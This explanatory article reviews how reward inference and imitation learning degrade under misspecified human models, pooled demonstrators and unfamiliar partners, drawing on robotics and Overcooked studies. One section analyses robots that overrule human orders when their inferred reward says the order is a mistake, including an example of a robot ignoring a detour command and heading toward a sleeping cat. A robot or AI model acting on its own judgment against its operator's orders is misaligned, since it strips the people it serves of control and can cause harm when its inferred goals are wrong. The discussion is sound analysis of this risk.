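*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures the distance between two rewards instead of requiring an exact match. The distance is 0 if the rewards rank all policies in the same order, 1 if they rank them in opposite orders, and about 0.5 if they are unrelated. It also gives an upper bound on how much a robot can lose by pursuing one reward instead of the other. A wrong β still does no harm by this measure. But if the discount factor is wrong by any amount, no standard model can guarantee a distance below 0.5.

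This happens because large rewards can cancel out at one discount factor but not at another. Suppose the coffee robot can go straight to the desk or stop at the kitchen counter on the way. Take any reward and add 90 points for reaching the counter and −100 for the next step, from the counter to the desk. A learner that assumes a discount factor of 0.9 values this addition at 90 − 0.9 × 100 = 0, so it can't tell from behaviour whether the addition belongs in the reward. If the robot then plans with the person's real discount factor of 0.95, the addition is worth 90 − 0.95 × 100 = −5, and stopping at the counter becomes less attractive. With additions of 9,000 and −10,000 points, the difference would be 500 points, enough to outweigh everything else in the reward.

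A wrong description of the machine causes the same problem. Suppose a worn robot arm slips, so that the command "right" is equally likely to move the cup straight right, up and right, or down and right. One reward gives 1 point for each of these movements. Another takes away 1 point for moving straight right and gives 2 points for each diagonal. Both average 1 point on the worn arm, so a person steering it would behave the same under either reward. On a repaired arm, which always moves straight right, the command earns 1 point under the first reward and loses 1 point under the second. A learner could make this kind of error if it watched the people who played Lunar Lander as if it ran more slowly than it did, and assumed that they knew the game's real speed.

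Skalse and Abate also show that a tiny error in the observed policy can completely reverse the inferred ranking, for any model in which behaviour changes smoothly with the reward. At β = 1, someone who prefers one path by 0.01 points takes it 50.25% of the time, and someone with the opposite preference takes it 49.75% of the time, so an error of half a percentage point is enough to mistake one person for the other. This result is less worrying than the one about discounting. The distance measure rescales all rewards to the same size, so reversing a trivial preference counts as much as reversing a strong one, but here the mistake would lose the person only 0.01 points per trip.

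All these results describe the worst case. A learner that favours simple rewards would leave out a pair of huge rewards that cancel, and most people's preferences probably include no such pair. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the possible rewards can remove the counterexamples. For instance, if only one transition in the task has a reward, a wrong discount factor no longer changes which policies are best. But the restriction must be correct, because a learner can't find the true reward if the engineer has excluded it.

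### When small errors stay small

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic, although they also begin with a worst case. They measure the error in the human model by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities the person and the model give to an action, averaged over the actions the person takes. It is zero if the probabilities match. They prove that, in tasks with continuous actions, an arbitrarily small divergence can produce an error in θ close to the largest possible.

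In Hong and colleagues' example, actions run from 0 to 1. A person with θ near 1 does best with high actions, and a person with θ near 0 does best with low ones. Suppose a person with θ near 0 is irrationally attracted to a very narrow range of actions next to 1. Because the range is so narrow, the person's overall behaviour hardly differs from the model's prediction. But if the only recorded action comes from that range, the learner infers a θ near 1. Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, because the bias would have to affect exactly the recorded actions and none of the almost identical ones beside them.

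Under stronger assumptions, they show that the average squared error in θ has a limit proportional to the divergence:

average squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × divergence

Here c measures how sharply the fit to the data worsens as θ moves away from its best-fitting value. With plenty of data, if the true θ is a distance d from the best-fitting θ, its average log-likelihood is lower by at least (c/2)d². At the true θ, the wrong model fits worse than the person's own policy by exactly the divergence. No value of θ can make the wrong model fit better than that policy, so (c/2)d² can't exceed the divergence.

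The limit applies to the squared error, so halving the largest possible error in θ requires a divergence four times smaller. The limit can also be too loose to be useful. Suppose the tower builder doesn't value safety but misjudges the odds. The true bonus is 0, and the model with that bonus predicts the stable tower 27% of the time, but the person builds it 75% of the time. The divergence is 0.50 and the squared error in the bonus is 4.4. If the engineer allows bonuses from −5 to 5, c is at most 0.0025, because the bonus barely affects choices that are already nearly certain. The limit is then at least 400, although no squared error in that range can exceed 100.

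Refining the human model could make the learned reward worse. Hong and colleagues conclude that refinement will steadily improve the reward, but their theorem proves only that it lowers the limit on the error. Something similar happened when Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained people to compare clips by partial return. The comparisons fitted the formula better, but the learned reward got worse.

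The theorem also requires that the data single out one best θ and that the probability of each action vary with θ in a well-behaved way. For example, an action that becomes less likely as a reward grows must not become more likely again as the reward grows further. Hong and colleagues give a simple counterexample on a 3-by-3 grid, where going up is the best move when θ is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not when it is between 4 and 6.

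These assumptions explain most of the disagreement with Skalse and Abate. For a wrong discount factor or false beliefs about a machine, Hong and colleagues derive limits that shrink to zero along with the error, while Skalse and Abate find that no guarantee is possible. If the data single out one θ, the learned reward can't contain two huge rewards that cancel. It is plausible that the data would do this for a coffee robot with three weights, but much less so for a neural network that can give any reward to any situation. Skalse and Abate add that distance between parameters is a poor measure of error, because two rewards can be numerically close and still rank policies in opposite orders.

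Hong and colleagues found that small model errors led to small reward errors. In three grid worlds, they simulated demonstrators who were short-sighted or underestimated the 30% chance of moving in an unintended direction. In Lunar Lander, where θ was the position of the landing pad, they simulated pilots who misjudged their thrusters or were still learning. They also recorded ten real people, who often crashed before reaching a pad off to one side because they didn't allow properly for gravity. Hong and colleagues trained a policy to imitate these people and treated it as the true human behaviour. As they moved the assumed model step by step from a near-optimal pilot to this policy, the estimate of the pad's position became more accurate.

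This is encouraging evidence from real behaviour, but the test was easy. The learner had to find only one number, and the series of models ended with one that was exactly right by construction. In practice, an engineer trying to improve a model doesn't know which changes will make it more accurate, and may correct one bias while leaving another that it had partly offset.

### A known flaw can be informative

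A robot can learn more from imperfect behaviour than from perfect behaviour if it has the right model of the imperfection. Hong and colleagues credit Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) with showing that knowing a person's type of irrationality can make reward inference better than it would be with an optimal demonstrator. For example, a perfectly rational person always goes round the laptop, whether they prefer that path by one point or by two. A person whose choices are randomly noisy, with β = 1, goes round 73% of the time in the first case and 88% in the second, so the robot can infer the strength of their preference from how often they make mistakes. This is also why, in Skalse and Abate's analysis, a correct Boltzmann model recovers the whole ranking of policies but a correct optimality model doesn't.

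The grid experiments by Rohin Shah and colleagues fit this pattern. The planner learned from known rewards earned about 99% of the maximum reward from the two noisy demonstrators who overvalued immediate rewards, but 87% from the optimal one. The experiments also show that a wrong model can reduce the reward much more than the demonstrator's flaw does. From the same noisy but unbiased demonstrator, a learner that assumed Boltzmann noise earned 91%, while one that assumed optimal behaviour earned 9%.

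The model of the person's options matters as much as the model of their reasoning. In the spilled-coffee example, the robot overestimated what someone could do, so it concluded that they wanted to spill the coffee. Freedman, Shah and Dragan studied such errors in 2020 and, according to Skalse and Abate's summary, found that the consequences are sometimes catastrophic.

Leaving out an option that the person could have taken is often less harmful than including one they couldn't. If the person's choices follow Luce's axiom, the odds between the remaining options stay the same, so the robot only misses comparisons with the omitted option. This no longer holds if the engineer leaves out options because of what the person chose.

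People who know they are teaching may also exaggerate. Someone who wants the cup to stay 10 cm from the laptop might keep it 40 cm away to make the point clear. A robot that takes the movement literally will learn to keep 40 cm away, which wastes a little time. A robot that expects people to exaggerate fourfold would learn the correct distance from this teacher, but if somebody else demonstrates 10 cm without exaggerating, it will conclude that 2.5 cm is enough. In this example, taking people literally is the safer mistake, though in a narrow corridor a 40 cm margin could stop the robot from delivering the coffee.

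### Should a robot overrule an order?

*Should Robots be Obedient?*, a 2017 paper by Milli, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and Russell, considers a robot that acts on the reward it has inferred and may therefore disobey an order.

Overruling a person helps when their orders contain random slips. Suppose someone prefers the path round the laptop by one point and gives orders with β = 1. They ask for the better path 73% of the time, so a robot that obeys every order takes it equally often. A robot that has heard 11 such orders and follows the majority has a 95% chance of choosing the better path. It will ignore some of the person's orders, and the person will usually be better off.

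How readily the robot disobeys depends on β. Suppose it is 95% confident that the person prefers going round to going over by one point, and the person then orders it to go over. At β = 1, its confidence falls only to 87% and it overrules the order. At β = 5, its confidence falls to 11% and it obeys. So a wrong β can change how the robot responds to a single order, even though it does no harm to the ranking when data are unlimited. An engineer can estimate β from tasks where the person's reward is known.

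Overruling a person's order becomes dangerous when the robot is wrong about what the person cares about. Suppose a cat is asleep on the usual route, and the robot's reward covers only the length of the path, the time spent above the laptop and the tilt of the cup. After 50 demonstrations without a cat, the robot is confident about all three weights. When the person orders a detour, nothing in the reward justifies one, so the robot treats the order as a mistake and carries on towards the cat. An obedient robot would have avoided the cat even with the same incomplete reward. Armstrong and Mindermann cite the 2017 paper for the danger that a misspecified model of the reward can lead to "disastrous decisions with high confidence".

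The tower learner would make the same mistake. When the unstable tower falls 70% of the time, the learned reward favours it by 9.4 points. If the person asks for the stable tower, the robot interprets the request as a slip, which has odds of about 1 in 12,000 under the Boltzmann model with β = 1, and reaches for the wrong cup. If the person asks again, the probability of two independent slips is about 1 in 150 million under the same model. A wrong model is then a much more likely explanation, and a robot that checks for such surprises can obey the person while an engineer looks for the error.

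## What happens when data from many people are pooled?

A robot that learns from one person makes errors by misreading that person, but data from several people can conflict even if nobody has made a mistake. Engineers often pool the data anyway because one person can rarely record enough. The damage depends on how the people differ and on whether the robot learns a policy or a reward.

### Averaging two good routes

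Suppose 20 people steer the coffee robot past a laptop that is 40 cm wide. Ten of them pass 30 cm to the left of its centre and ten pass 30 cm to the right, so everyone clears it by 10 cm. An engineer then clones their behaviour with squared error, the simplest way to fit a policy that outputs a single action. The training program looks for the sideways position x that minimises

½(x + 30)² + ½(x − 30)² = x² + 900

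The minimum is at x = 0, over the middle of the laptop. Each route people took has an error of 1,800, twice as much. More demonstrations in the same proportions wouldn't move the minimum, and even a large majority going one way may not move it far enough to clear the laptop. If 16 of the 20 people go right, the average path runs 18 cm to the right of the centre, which is still above the laptop.

Averaging two good actions is harmless when the action between them is also good. If all 20 people pass on the left, at distances between 25 and 35 cm, their average is a good path. Bain and Sammut kept each pilot's data separate because the action in between can be worse than either original.

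A policy that outputs probabilities, commonly as a bell curve around the predicted action, can fail in the same way. The bell curve that best fits these 20 people is centred over the laptop with a standard deviation of 30 cm, so about half of the paths drawn from it would still cross the laptop. The engineer needs an output with two peaks, such as a mixture of two narrow bell curves, one for each route.

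The policy with two peaks avoids the laptop, but it goes left on half of its trips and right on the other half, whoever it is serving. If the 20 people differed only in habit, users may not mind. But if someone goes left because they dislike the arm passing close to their right hand, the robot will pass on the wrong side on half of the trips. Fitting the data better can't help, because the policy's input describes the table but not the person.

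### When disagreement looks like noise

Pooled preference comparisons can go wrong without any visible crash. Suppose 100 labellers compare a fast path with a cautious one. Sixty always choose the fast path, 40 always choose the cautious one, and nobody ever wavers. A single Boltzmann reward for all of them reproduces the 60% exactly if

β × (R(fast) − R(cautious)) = ln(0.6 / 0.4) ≈ 0.41

An engineer would infer the same reward from one indecisive person who leans slightly towards speed. The formula has no term for disagreement between people, so the disagreement ends up as noise. A robot that maximises this reward takes the fast path every time and never gives the 40 cautious people what they want.

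Asking everyone the same question twice would expose the mistake. The real labellers would all repeat their answers, whereas a person with the fitted reward would repeat theirs only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). But the engineer can run this check only if the dataset records who gave each answer.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call such missing information "hidden context". The term covers anything that affects people's answers but is not an input to the learned reward, such as who the labeller is, what day it is, or which instructions the labeller received. They study chatbots, but they analyse the same Boltzmann model that roboticists use. In their main example, a company trains a college-admissions chatbot on feedback from its customers. Most of them have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American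 aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. This slightly benefits the majority but greatly harms the students who needed the grant.

The same can happen with the coffee robot. Suppose the fast path is worth 1 point more than the cautious path to each of the 60 people, and 10 points less to each of the 40, perhaps because they are unsteady on their feet. On average, the cautious path is then better by 3.4 points. The comparisons don't show this, because people who always choose the path they prefer give the same answers however strongly they feel. If the labellers instead made Boltzmann errors with β = 1, only 44% of their answers would favour the fast path, and the pooled reward would correctly lean towards caution even though the labellers were less reliable.

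With more than two options, the fitted reward follows a voting rule. Let p(a, b) be the share of answers that prefer a to b. The average of p(a, b) over the rivals of a is its Borda count, named after the rule. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if the data are unlimited and every pair comes up equally often, a single Boltzmann reward ranks the options by their Borda counts. The reason lies in the condition for the best fit. At that point, no small change to R(a) can improve the likelihood, which requires, for every option a,

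Σ σ(R(a) − R(b)) = Σ p(a, b), with both sums over all rivals b

Here σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)), the Boltzmann probability for two options at β = 1. An option with more reward has a larger sum on the left, so it must also have a larger sum on the right, which is its Borda count times the number of rivals. (The theorem adds a small penalty on large rewards, so that a best fit always exists.)

Borda counts can overrule a majority. This happens if the comparisons also include a long detour through the kitchen, which everyone likes less than the cautious path. The 60 people rank the options fast, cautious, detour, and the other 40 rank them cautious, detour, fast. The cautious path wins the Borda count, even though 60 of the 100 people prefer the fast one.

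| Option | Wins against fast | Wins against cautious | Wins against detour | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Cautious | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Detour | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The fast path beats both rivals head to head, but the cautious path has the highest average. The fitted reward puts the cautious path first by about 0.31 points and predicts that 58% of people would choose it over the fast one, although only 40% do. The engineer reversed the robot's behaviour by including a bad option in the comparisons, even though nobody's preferences changed. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), a survey, notes more generally that Borda counts can reject an option that beats every other one head to head.

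Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that labellers who understand the rule also have a reason to lie. If the 60 people pretended to prefer the detour to the cautious path, the cautious path's Borda count would fall from 70% to 40%, and the robot would go back to the fast path.

The table does contain a clue that the labellers disagree. If the answers came from one noisy person, a path that always beats the detour should also beat the fast path more often than the detour does, yet both beat it 40% of the time. No single Boltzmann reward can produce that pattern. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, which estimates a range of possible scores for each option instead of one number, so the engineer can treat a wide range as a sign of possible hidden context. On chatbot data that mixed labels for helpfulness with labels for avoiding harm, the method detected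 the conflict automatically. It doesn't identify who wants what. With only two options and anonymous answers, disagreement can't be detected, because a 60% share could come from either a divided group or an indecisive one.

The Borda theorem assumes that the reward can assign any value to each option. A robot's reward with three weights can't do that, so its ranking may differ from the Borda counts. The example with 60 fast and 40 cautious people doesn't rely on this assumption.

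### Six operators against one expert

The best-known figures on pooling robot demonstrations come from robomimic. In *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021) compared two of its datasets for each of several simulated tasks. One experienced operator recorded 200 demonstrations for the first dataset. Two experienced, two adequate and two inexperienced operators recorded 50 each for the second.

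They trained several kinds of policy on both datasets. Plain behaviour cloning chooses each action from the current situation alone. A second version adds a recurrent neural network, which gives the policy a memory of earlier moments. In the Can task, the robot moves a drink can from one bin to another. In Square, it fits a square nut onto a rod. In Transport, two arms retrieve a hammer and hand it over. The table gives success rates in per cent.

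| Task | Plain cloning, one expert | Plain cloning, six operators | With memory, one expert | With memory, six operators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can | 95.3 | 86.0 | 100 | 100 |
| Square | 78.7 | 52.7 | 84.0 | 78.0 |
| Transport | 17.3 | 11.3 | 71.3 | 65.3 |
| Square, from camera images | 62.0 | 46.0 | 82.0 | 76.7 |
| Transport, from camera images | 55.3 | 18.7 | 72.0 | 42.0 |

These results date from 2021, before large pretrained robot policies became common, and give the highest success rate in each training run, averaged over three runs. On Square, the six operators supplied 100 more demonstrations than the expert, yet success with their data was 26 percentage points lower for plain cloning and 6 points lower for the policy with memory. A plausible explanation is that the robot's recent movements show which operator's method it is following, so the policy with memory can continue that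 method instead of blending several. But on Transport from camera images, the policy with memory still lost 30 points. Memory also helped without pooling, raising success on the single expert's Transport data from 17.3% to 71.3%.

Another test supports the averaging explanation more directly. The policy with memory normally outputs a mixture of bell curves. When Mandlekar and colleagues replaced the mixture with a single predicted action, success on the six-operator data dropped considerably, with a 58% relative drop on Transport. We would expect this if the policy had to average conflicting routes, although the conflict could also come from one operator switching between routes.

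Mandlekar and colleagues also split the six operators into a better, an okay and a worse pair, with 100 demonstrations from each. On Square, this gives a picture of when weaker data help:

| Demonstrations of Square | Plain cloning | With memory |
|---|---|---|
| Better pair (100) | 58.7 | 66.0 |
| Better and okay pairs (200) | 56.7 | 74.0 |
| Better and worse pairs (200) | 46.7 | 73.3 |
| All six operators (300) | 52.7 | 78.0 |
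| One expert (200) | 78.7 | 84.0 |

Adding the worse pair's demonstrations to the better pair's lowered plain cloning's score by 12 points but raised the score of the policy with memory by 7. On the easier Can task, plain cloning's score fell 7 points with the worse pair's data added and rose 7 with the okay pair's. So weaker demonstrations helped if the policy had memory, or if the task was easy and the demonstrations weren't much weaker.

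None of these comparisons separates the effects of skill and diversity. Going from one expert to six operators changes the number of people, their average skill and the number of demonstrations. Adding the worse pair lowers the average skill and brings in two more people's habits. Mandlekar and colleagues attribute the losses to "suboptimal and multimodal data", which covers both. A cleaner experiment would compare 50 demonstrations from each of six equally skilled operators with 300 from one of them.

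Belkhale, Cui and Sadigh offer a theory of why conflicting actions are costly. A cloned policy that errs slightly ends up in a situation that no demonstration covers, where it errs more. Belkhale, Cui and Sadigh (2023), in *Data Quality in Imitation Learning*, measure how far the situations the robot visits drift from those the demonstrator visits. For a task of H steps, counted from t = 0, they prove that

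drift ≤ (1/H) Σₜ (H − t) × (action mismatch at step t)

The mismatch is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the policy's action probabilities and the demonstrator's. In a task of 100 steps, a mismatch has a weight of 100 at the first step and 1 at the last. When people differ on whether to go left or right, they usually do so early, where the formula allows a mismatch to do the most damage.

In several datasets from human operators, Belkhale and colleagues found that less consistent actions in the same situation often went with lower success. This correlation has the same confound as robomimic, because unskilled operators tend to be inconsistent. The theory also implies that inconsistency isn't harmful in itself, since the mismatch depends on the policy as well as the people. For example, a policy with two peaks can exactly match an even split between left and right.

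### Do scale and newer policies remove the problem?

Many newer robots use diffusion policies, which start from random numbers and refine them step by step into a movement. Different random starts can lead to different routes, so a diffusion policy can in principle represent as many routes as people take, but it may learn only one. In a workshop paper, *Explicitly capturing demonstrator multi-modality for distillation into diffusion policies* (2026), a conventionally trained diffusion policy generated ten movements for an object with four possible grasps, and all ten approached the same grasp. The paper attributes this to the training data, in which each observation comes with a single recorded movement.

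Two camera images are almost never identical, so a flexible network can learn to associate each image with whatever the operator did next. The robot then takes one route and avoids the laptop, but its choice of route may depend on an incidental detail, such as exactly where the cup stood. The paper's own method produced movements towards three of the four grasps. It suits simulation, where the engineer can reset the scene between demonstrations.

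More data doesn't necessarily make variety more useful either. In *Geometric Entropy*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2026) controlled how much the shapes of paths varied in a dataset. In simulation, a motion-planning program sent a robot arm to its target through an extra point, which could be anywhere on a narrow or a wide circle. They scored each dataset by the number of independent path shapes and how far apart those shapes were. By this score, a dataset in which the arm always takes the same wide detour is nearly as uniform as one in which it always goes straight to the target.

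Diffusion policies trained on 100 to 1,000 of these demonstrations improved as variety increased, up to a point, and then got worse. The best amount of variety was lower for larger datasets. Luo and colleagues also fine-tuned π0.5, a large pretrained model from the company Physical Intelligence, and its success fell as variety increased, with no initial rise. They suggest that a policy trained from scratch needs varied paths to learn how to recover from unfamiliar positions, while a model whose training already covered many positions gets only the ambiguity. On a real arm, with demonstrations by three people, success rose and then fell as variety increased in one task and only fell in two others.

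If that explanation is right, scale could make conflicting routes relatively more harmful. But the experiments deliberately changed the shape of paths and didn't measure the effect of adding more people to a dataset. Each model was also trained or fine-tuned on only one task at a time.

Pooling may work better across many tasks than within one. BC-Z, a robot-learning system from 2021, learned from more than 100 tasks. According to the summary in *HubEgo-100K* (Amirian, Sprecher and colleagues, 2026), pooling data from several robots and operators made a single task harder to learn, but pooling across many tasks overcame this difficulty. Perhaps operators who perform one task differently still share many movements, such as reaching for an object and closing the gripper on it, and a policy learns these movements when they recur in every task. Because the data came from different robots as well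 as different people, the result can't show how well scale handles differences between people alone.

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025) directly examine differences between operators in *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?* The team includes staff of the robot company AgiBot and used its collection of more than a million demonstrations, all recorded on one type of robot. They conclude that these differences can confuse a policy. They consider different routes, such as pushing a block from the left or the right, to be meaningful strategies that a policy should keep, but argue that differences in speed are mostly unwanted variation.

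Differences in speed cause trouble because many policies predict a short burst of movement at once. If two operators follow the same path at different speeds, the same camera image is paired with a burst that ends halfway for one operator and at the goal for the other. Shi and colleagues trained a network with squared error to predict the typical speed from the camera images. They then stretched or compressed each recorded burst towards that speed, keeping its length between 0.5 and 1.5 times the original. The averaging is deliberate, and it makes sense because a speed between a fast one and a slow one usually works.

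Shi and colleagues pretrained a large model called GO-1 on a tenth of the data, fine-tuned it on four household tasks, and scored each attempt from 0 to 1. Evening out the speeds in both pretraining and fine-tuning raised the average score from 0.46 to 0.53, about the same gain as using 2.5 times as much pretraining data. Pouring water improved most, from 0.20 to 0.32. In a separate test with only 15 demonstrations for fine-tuning, the score for making a sandwich rose from 0.35 to 0.52. So variation in speed still hurt performance even with a large dataset. But the comparison doesn't isolate differences between people, because a single operator also speeds up and slows down. Shi and colleagues note that their method can't be used for tasks such as table tennis, where speed affects the result.

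Users may also care about speed. The 60 fast and 40 cautious labellers disagreed about it, and an operator who moves slowly near people may want the robot to do the same. Removing differences in speed makes the policy easier to train, but it also removes the evidence that some people want a slower robot.

Training on DROID, another large dataset, has had mixed results. DROID contains 350 hours of robot demonstrations by 50 people in 564 scenes. Amirian and colleagues report that adding it to a policy's training data raised success by 22 percentage points over the next best alternative in familiar conditions and by 17 in new ones. But Shi and colleagues cite OpenVLA, a large pretrained policy that performed better after its developers removed DROID from the training data. Neither result shows whether differences among the operators were responsible, because DROID's scenes, objects and camera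 positions also vary.

Most evidence that diverse data help concerns variety in places and objects, not in people. In the research that Amirian and colleagues review, π0.5 generally did better in unfamiliar homes as the number of training locations rose from 3 to 104. Data from a new operator often also come from a new kitchen, and the benefit of the new kitchen could hide the harm from the operator's different habits.

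Some developers now also train robots on egocentric video, which people record with a head-mounted camera while they work. One such dataset, *HubEgo-100K* from the data company Hub Labs, contains 10,124 hours of video recorded by 12,227 people. The company promotes the dataset for its diversity, but Amirian and colleagues write that no controlled study of this kind of pretraining has yet varied the number of demonstrators while holding the hours fixed. They suggest that their dataset makes such a study possible because it labels each recording with an anonymous code for the person. The study would still need care, because adding people to the training data would usually add places too. Each person filmed in their own workplace or home, and only 21.7% appear in more than one type of setting.

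### Filtering and weighting the demonstrators

An engineer can leave out the poor demonstrations instead of building a policy that copes with everyone's data. *Learning to Discern* (Kuhar, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) does this with a small number of quality labels. It cuts each demonstration into short segments and trains a network to score segments from good demonstrations above those from bad ones. The network then rates new demonstrations, and the robot learns from the ones with the highest ratings.

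Kuhar and colleagues tested the method on robomimic's Square data. From a pool of unlabelled demonstrations by operators it had already seen, the method found 43 of the 50 best. A random choice of 50 would have included about 17. They argue that some labels are unavoidable, because equally good people do a task in different ways. A method that relies on how much actions vary, or on how closely they match one expert, can therefore rate an unusual style as unskilled.

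Filtering also throws away information. In the 2021 experiments, the policy with memory did better on Square when it was trained on the worse pair's demonstrations as well as the better pair's. An engineer with only 100 good demonstrations may therefore do better to keep the weak ones. A filter trained on Robomimic's labels could also learn to reject slow demonstrations, because the weaker operators took longer to finish. That would be sensible for putting a nut on a rod, but in a home it could discard demonstrations from people who are slow because they are careful.

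Weighting is a gentler option, in which every demonstration counts but the experts' count for more. Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Imitating the Imperfect*, estimate the weights from the demonstrations themselves. They assume that demonstrator i produces each pair of a state s and an action a from a mixture:

ρᵢ(s, a) = αᵢ · ρ*(s, a) + (1 − αᵢ) · ρ_sub(s, a)

Here ρ* is the behaviour of an optimal policy, ρ_sub is the behaviour of a worse one, and αᵢ is the person's expertise, from 0 to 1. A network learns to guess which demonstrator produced each pair. An action typical of people with high expertise is probably optimal, and someone who often takes such actions probably has high expertise. The method alternates between these two estimates, then trains a policy with a reward based on the probability that each action is optimal.

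The estimates alone don't show which of the two behaviours is the good one, because replacing every αᵢ with 1 − αᵢ and swapping the two behaviours fits the data equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann's proof centres on the same problem, since a person who pursues one goal can look exactly like a person who fails at the opposite one. Pan and colleagues resolve the ambiguity by asking an expert to check a few actions. They use five checks in their main experiments and find that a single check works about as well.

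The method performs well in the setting it was built for. Six simulated demonstrators, with expertise ranging from 0.1 to 0.9, controlled simulated walking and swimming robots. On a four-legged robot, the new method earned a reward of about 6,085, compared with 1,342 for behaviour cloning and 5,660 for another imitation method that received only the optimal data. When every demonstrator's expertise was between 0.05 and 0.15, the new method still beat all the others trained on the mixed data, although on a two-legged robot it scored lower than the method given only optimal data (2,962 against 3,533). Pan and colleagues used no human demonstrators. They created each simulated one by mixing the actions of a fully trained policy with those of an earlier version of it, which guaranteed that the data fit the formula the method assumes.

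On the right-hand side of the formula, the subscript i appears only on the expertise, so people share one optimal behaviour and one inferior behaviour and differ only in how often they produce each. The method drops the assumption that people are equally skilled but keeps the assumption that they want the same thing. The second assumption is reasonable for operators who all have to fit a nut onto a rod, provided they do it in the same way.

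This assumption works poorly when people want different things. Suppose six skilled people teach the coffee robot, and four always take the fast path while two always take the cautious one. The formula fits perfectly if the four have an expertise of 1 and the two have an expertise of 0, or the other way round. As a safeguard, the method restarts the calculation if the estimates come out too similar, but these are as far apart as they can be. The result then depends on whether the expert who checks the labels prefers speed or caution, and the robot learns to treat the group with the other preference as incompetent.

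## What happens when the robot meets a partner it was not trained for?

A robot that works alongside someone plans its actions around what it predicts that person will do, so a wrong prediction changes what both of them do. If the coffee robot moves right to make room for someone it expects to step left, and that person steps right instead, both have to stop. They are then in a situation the robot never planned for, and its next prediction may be worse.

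*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) explains why an unfamiliar partner is a bigger problem in teamwork than in competition. A program that plays chess or Go plans for its opponent's best reply, so an opponent's mistake can only help it. In one of the paper's small examples, the program plans for 3 points and gets 7 because the opponent makes a mistake. In another, where two players share the score, the program chooses a branch worth 8 points if its partner also chooses well, but the partner makes a mistake and they get 1, the worst possible result.

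Suppose the program could have taken a guaranteed 5 points instead. If the partner chooses well with probability p, trying for 8 is worth 8p + (1 − p) on average, which is more than 5 only if p is above 4/7. A program that assumes a perfect partner tries for 8 every time, even when p is lower. The cup-stacking robot made a similar mistake when it reached for a cup that suited a different tower from the one its partner was building.

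### Cooking with a copy of yourself

Carroll and colleagues tested this in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, and later researchers have used that version as a standard test. Two cooks share a small kitchen and try to deliver as many soups as they can. For each soup, they put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, pour it into a dish and deliver it for 20 points.

The study compared three kinds of agent, each a program that controls one cook. The first learned by playing with a copy of itself (self-play). The second learned in a group of three agents that practised with one another. The third practised with a model of a human player. To build that model, Carroll and colleagues recorded 12 to 17 games between pairs of people in each of five kitchens and applied behaviour cloning to half of the data. They trained a second model on the other half in the same way and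 used it as a simulated person for testing.

The first two kinds of agent scored very well with the partners they had trained with, but much worse with the simulated person, where they struggled to match even a plain behaviour clone. The simulated person's clumsiness can't explain the whole drop, because an agent trained directly with that partner scored far higher with it. The agent trained with the human model came closer to that level than the first two did.

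Sixty people then each played in all five kitchens with one kind of agent. The agent trained with the human model scored significantly more on average than either of the others, but its advantage depended on the kitchen.

| Kitchen | What makes it difficult | How the agent trained with the human model did with real people |
|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | The cooks easily collide | Better than both other agents, and than two people together |
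| Asymmetric Advantages | Each cook is better placed for different jobs | The same, but only from one of the two starting positions |
| Coordination Ring | The cooks have to get past each other on a loop | Better than both other agents, and than two people together |
| Forced Coordination | Neither cook can serve a soup alone | About level with the better of the other agents |
| Counter Circuit | It is faster to pass onions over the counter than to carry them round | About level with the better of the other agents |

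Carroll and colleagues suggest that the last two results were weaker because the human model was poor in those kitchens. Two clones playing together there scored well below an average pair of people.

In Asymmetric Advantages, the self-play agents used only one of the two pots and waited for the person to serve soup from it while the person filled the other. In Coordination Ring, they acted as if everyone would go round in a set direction for each part of the job, and kept bumping into people until the people gave way. The self-play agents' performance fell less in the human study than in the simulation because real people learn to give way and the simulated person didn't.

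The result of the human study also depends on which games are counted. Many participants were more interested in testing the agent than in cooking, for instance by blocking it, and Carroll and colleagues removed those games. With those games included, the advantage over self-play narrowly missed significance (p = 0.06), though the advantage over the agents trained in a group remained. A robot in a home will probably also meet people who block it to see how it reacts.

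Having a human model doesn't guarantee good teamwork either. In two of the kitchens, Carroll and colleagues tried an agent that searched for the best plan given a model of its partner. It did well with an exact model of the simulated person. When it instead used the clone made from the other half of the data as its model, the pair often got stuck repeating the same moves for the rest of the game. Carroll and colleagues had removed all randomness from the models to make the search feasible, so no random move could break the loop.

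### Practising with many partners

Recording human games for every kitchen is laborious, so other researchers tried to prepare agents for strangers without human data. Fictitious co-play (2021) trains several self-play agents from different random starting points and keeps copies from early, middle and late in training. A new agent then practises with all of them, which exposes it to different habits and levels of skill. *Maximum Entropy Population-Based Training for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2021) adds a bonus for partners that behave differently from one another, and tests the resulting agent with both real players and a simulated one. CoMeDi (2023) looks for partners that score badly together, since this suggests that they have different conventions. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) trains a model on simulated agents or recorded people to generate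 new partners.

Carroll and colleagues had suggested varying the kitchen instead of the partner during training. An agent that has to cook in many kitchens can't rely on a private routine for one kitchen, and may have to learn the more general habits that people use. Jha and colleagues tried this in 2025 and found that an agent trained only with itself, but in many kitchens, cooperated well with people.

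All these methods maximise a version of the same quantity:

average of S(π, π′; m) over partners π′ and kitchens m

Here S is the team's expected score when the agent follows policy π and its partner follows π′ in kitchen m. Ordinary self-play uses one kitchen, with π′ equal to π. Fictitious co-play also uses one kitchen but varies π′, while Jha and colleagues varied the kitchen and kept π′ equal to π.

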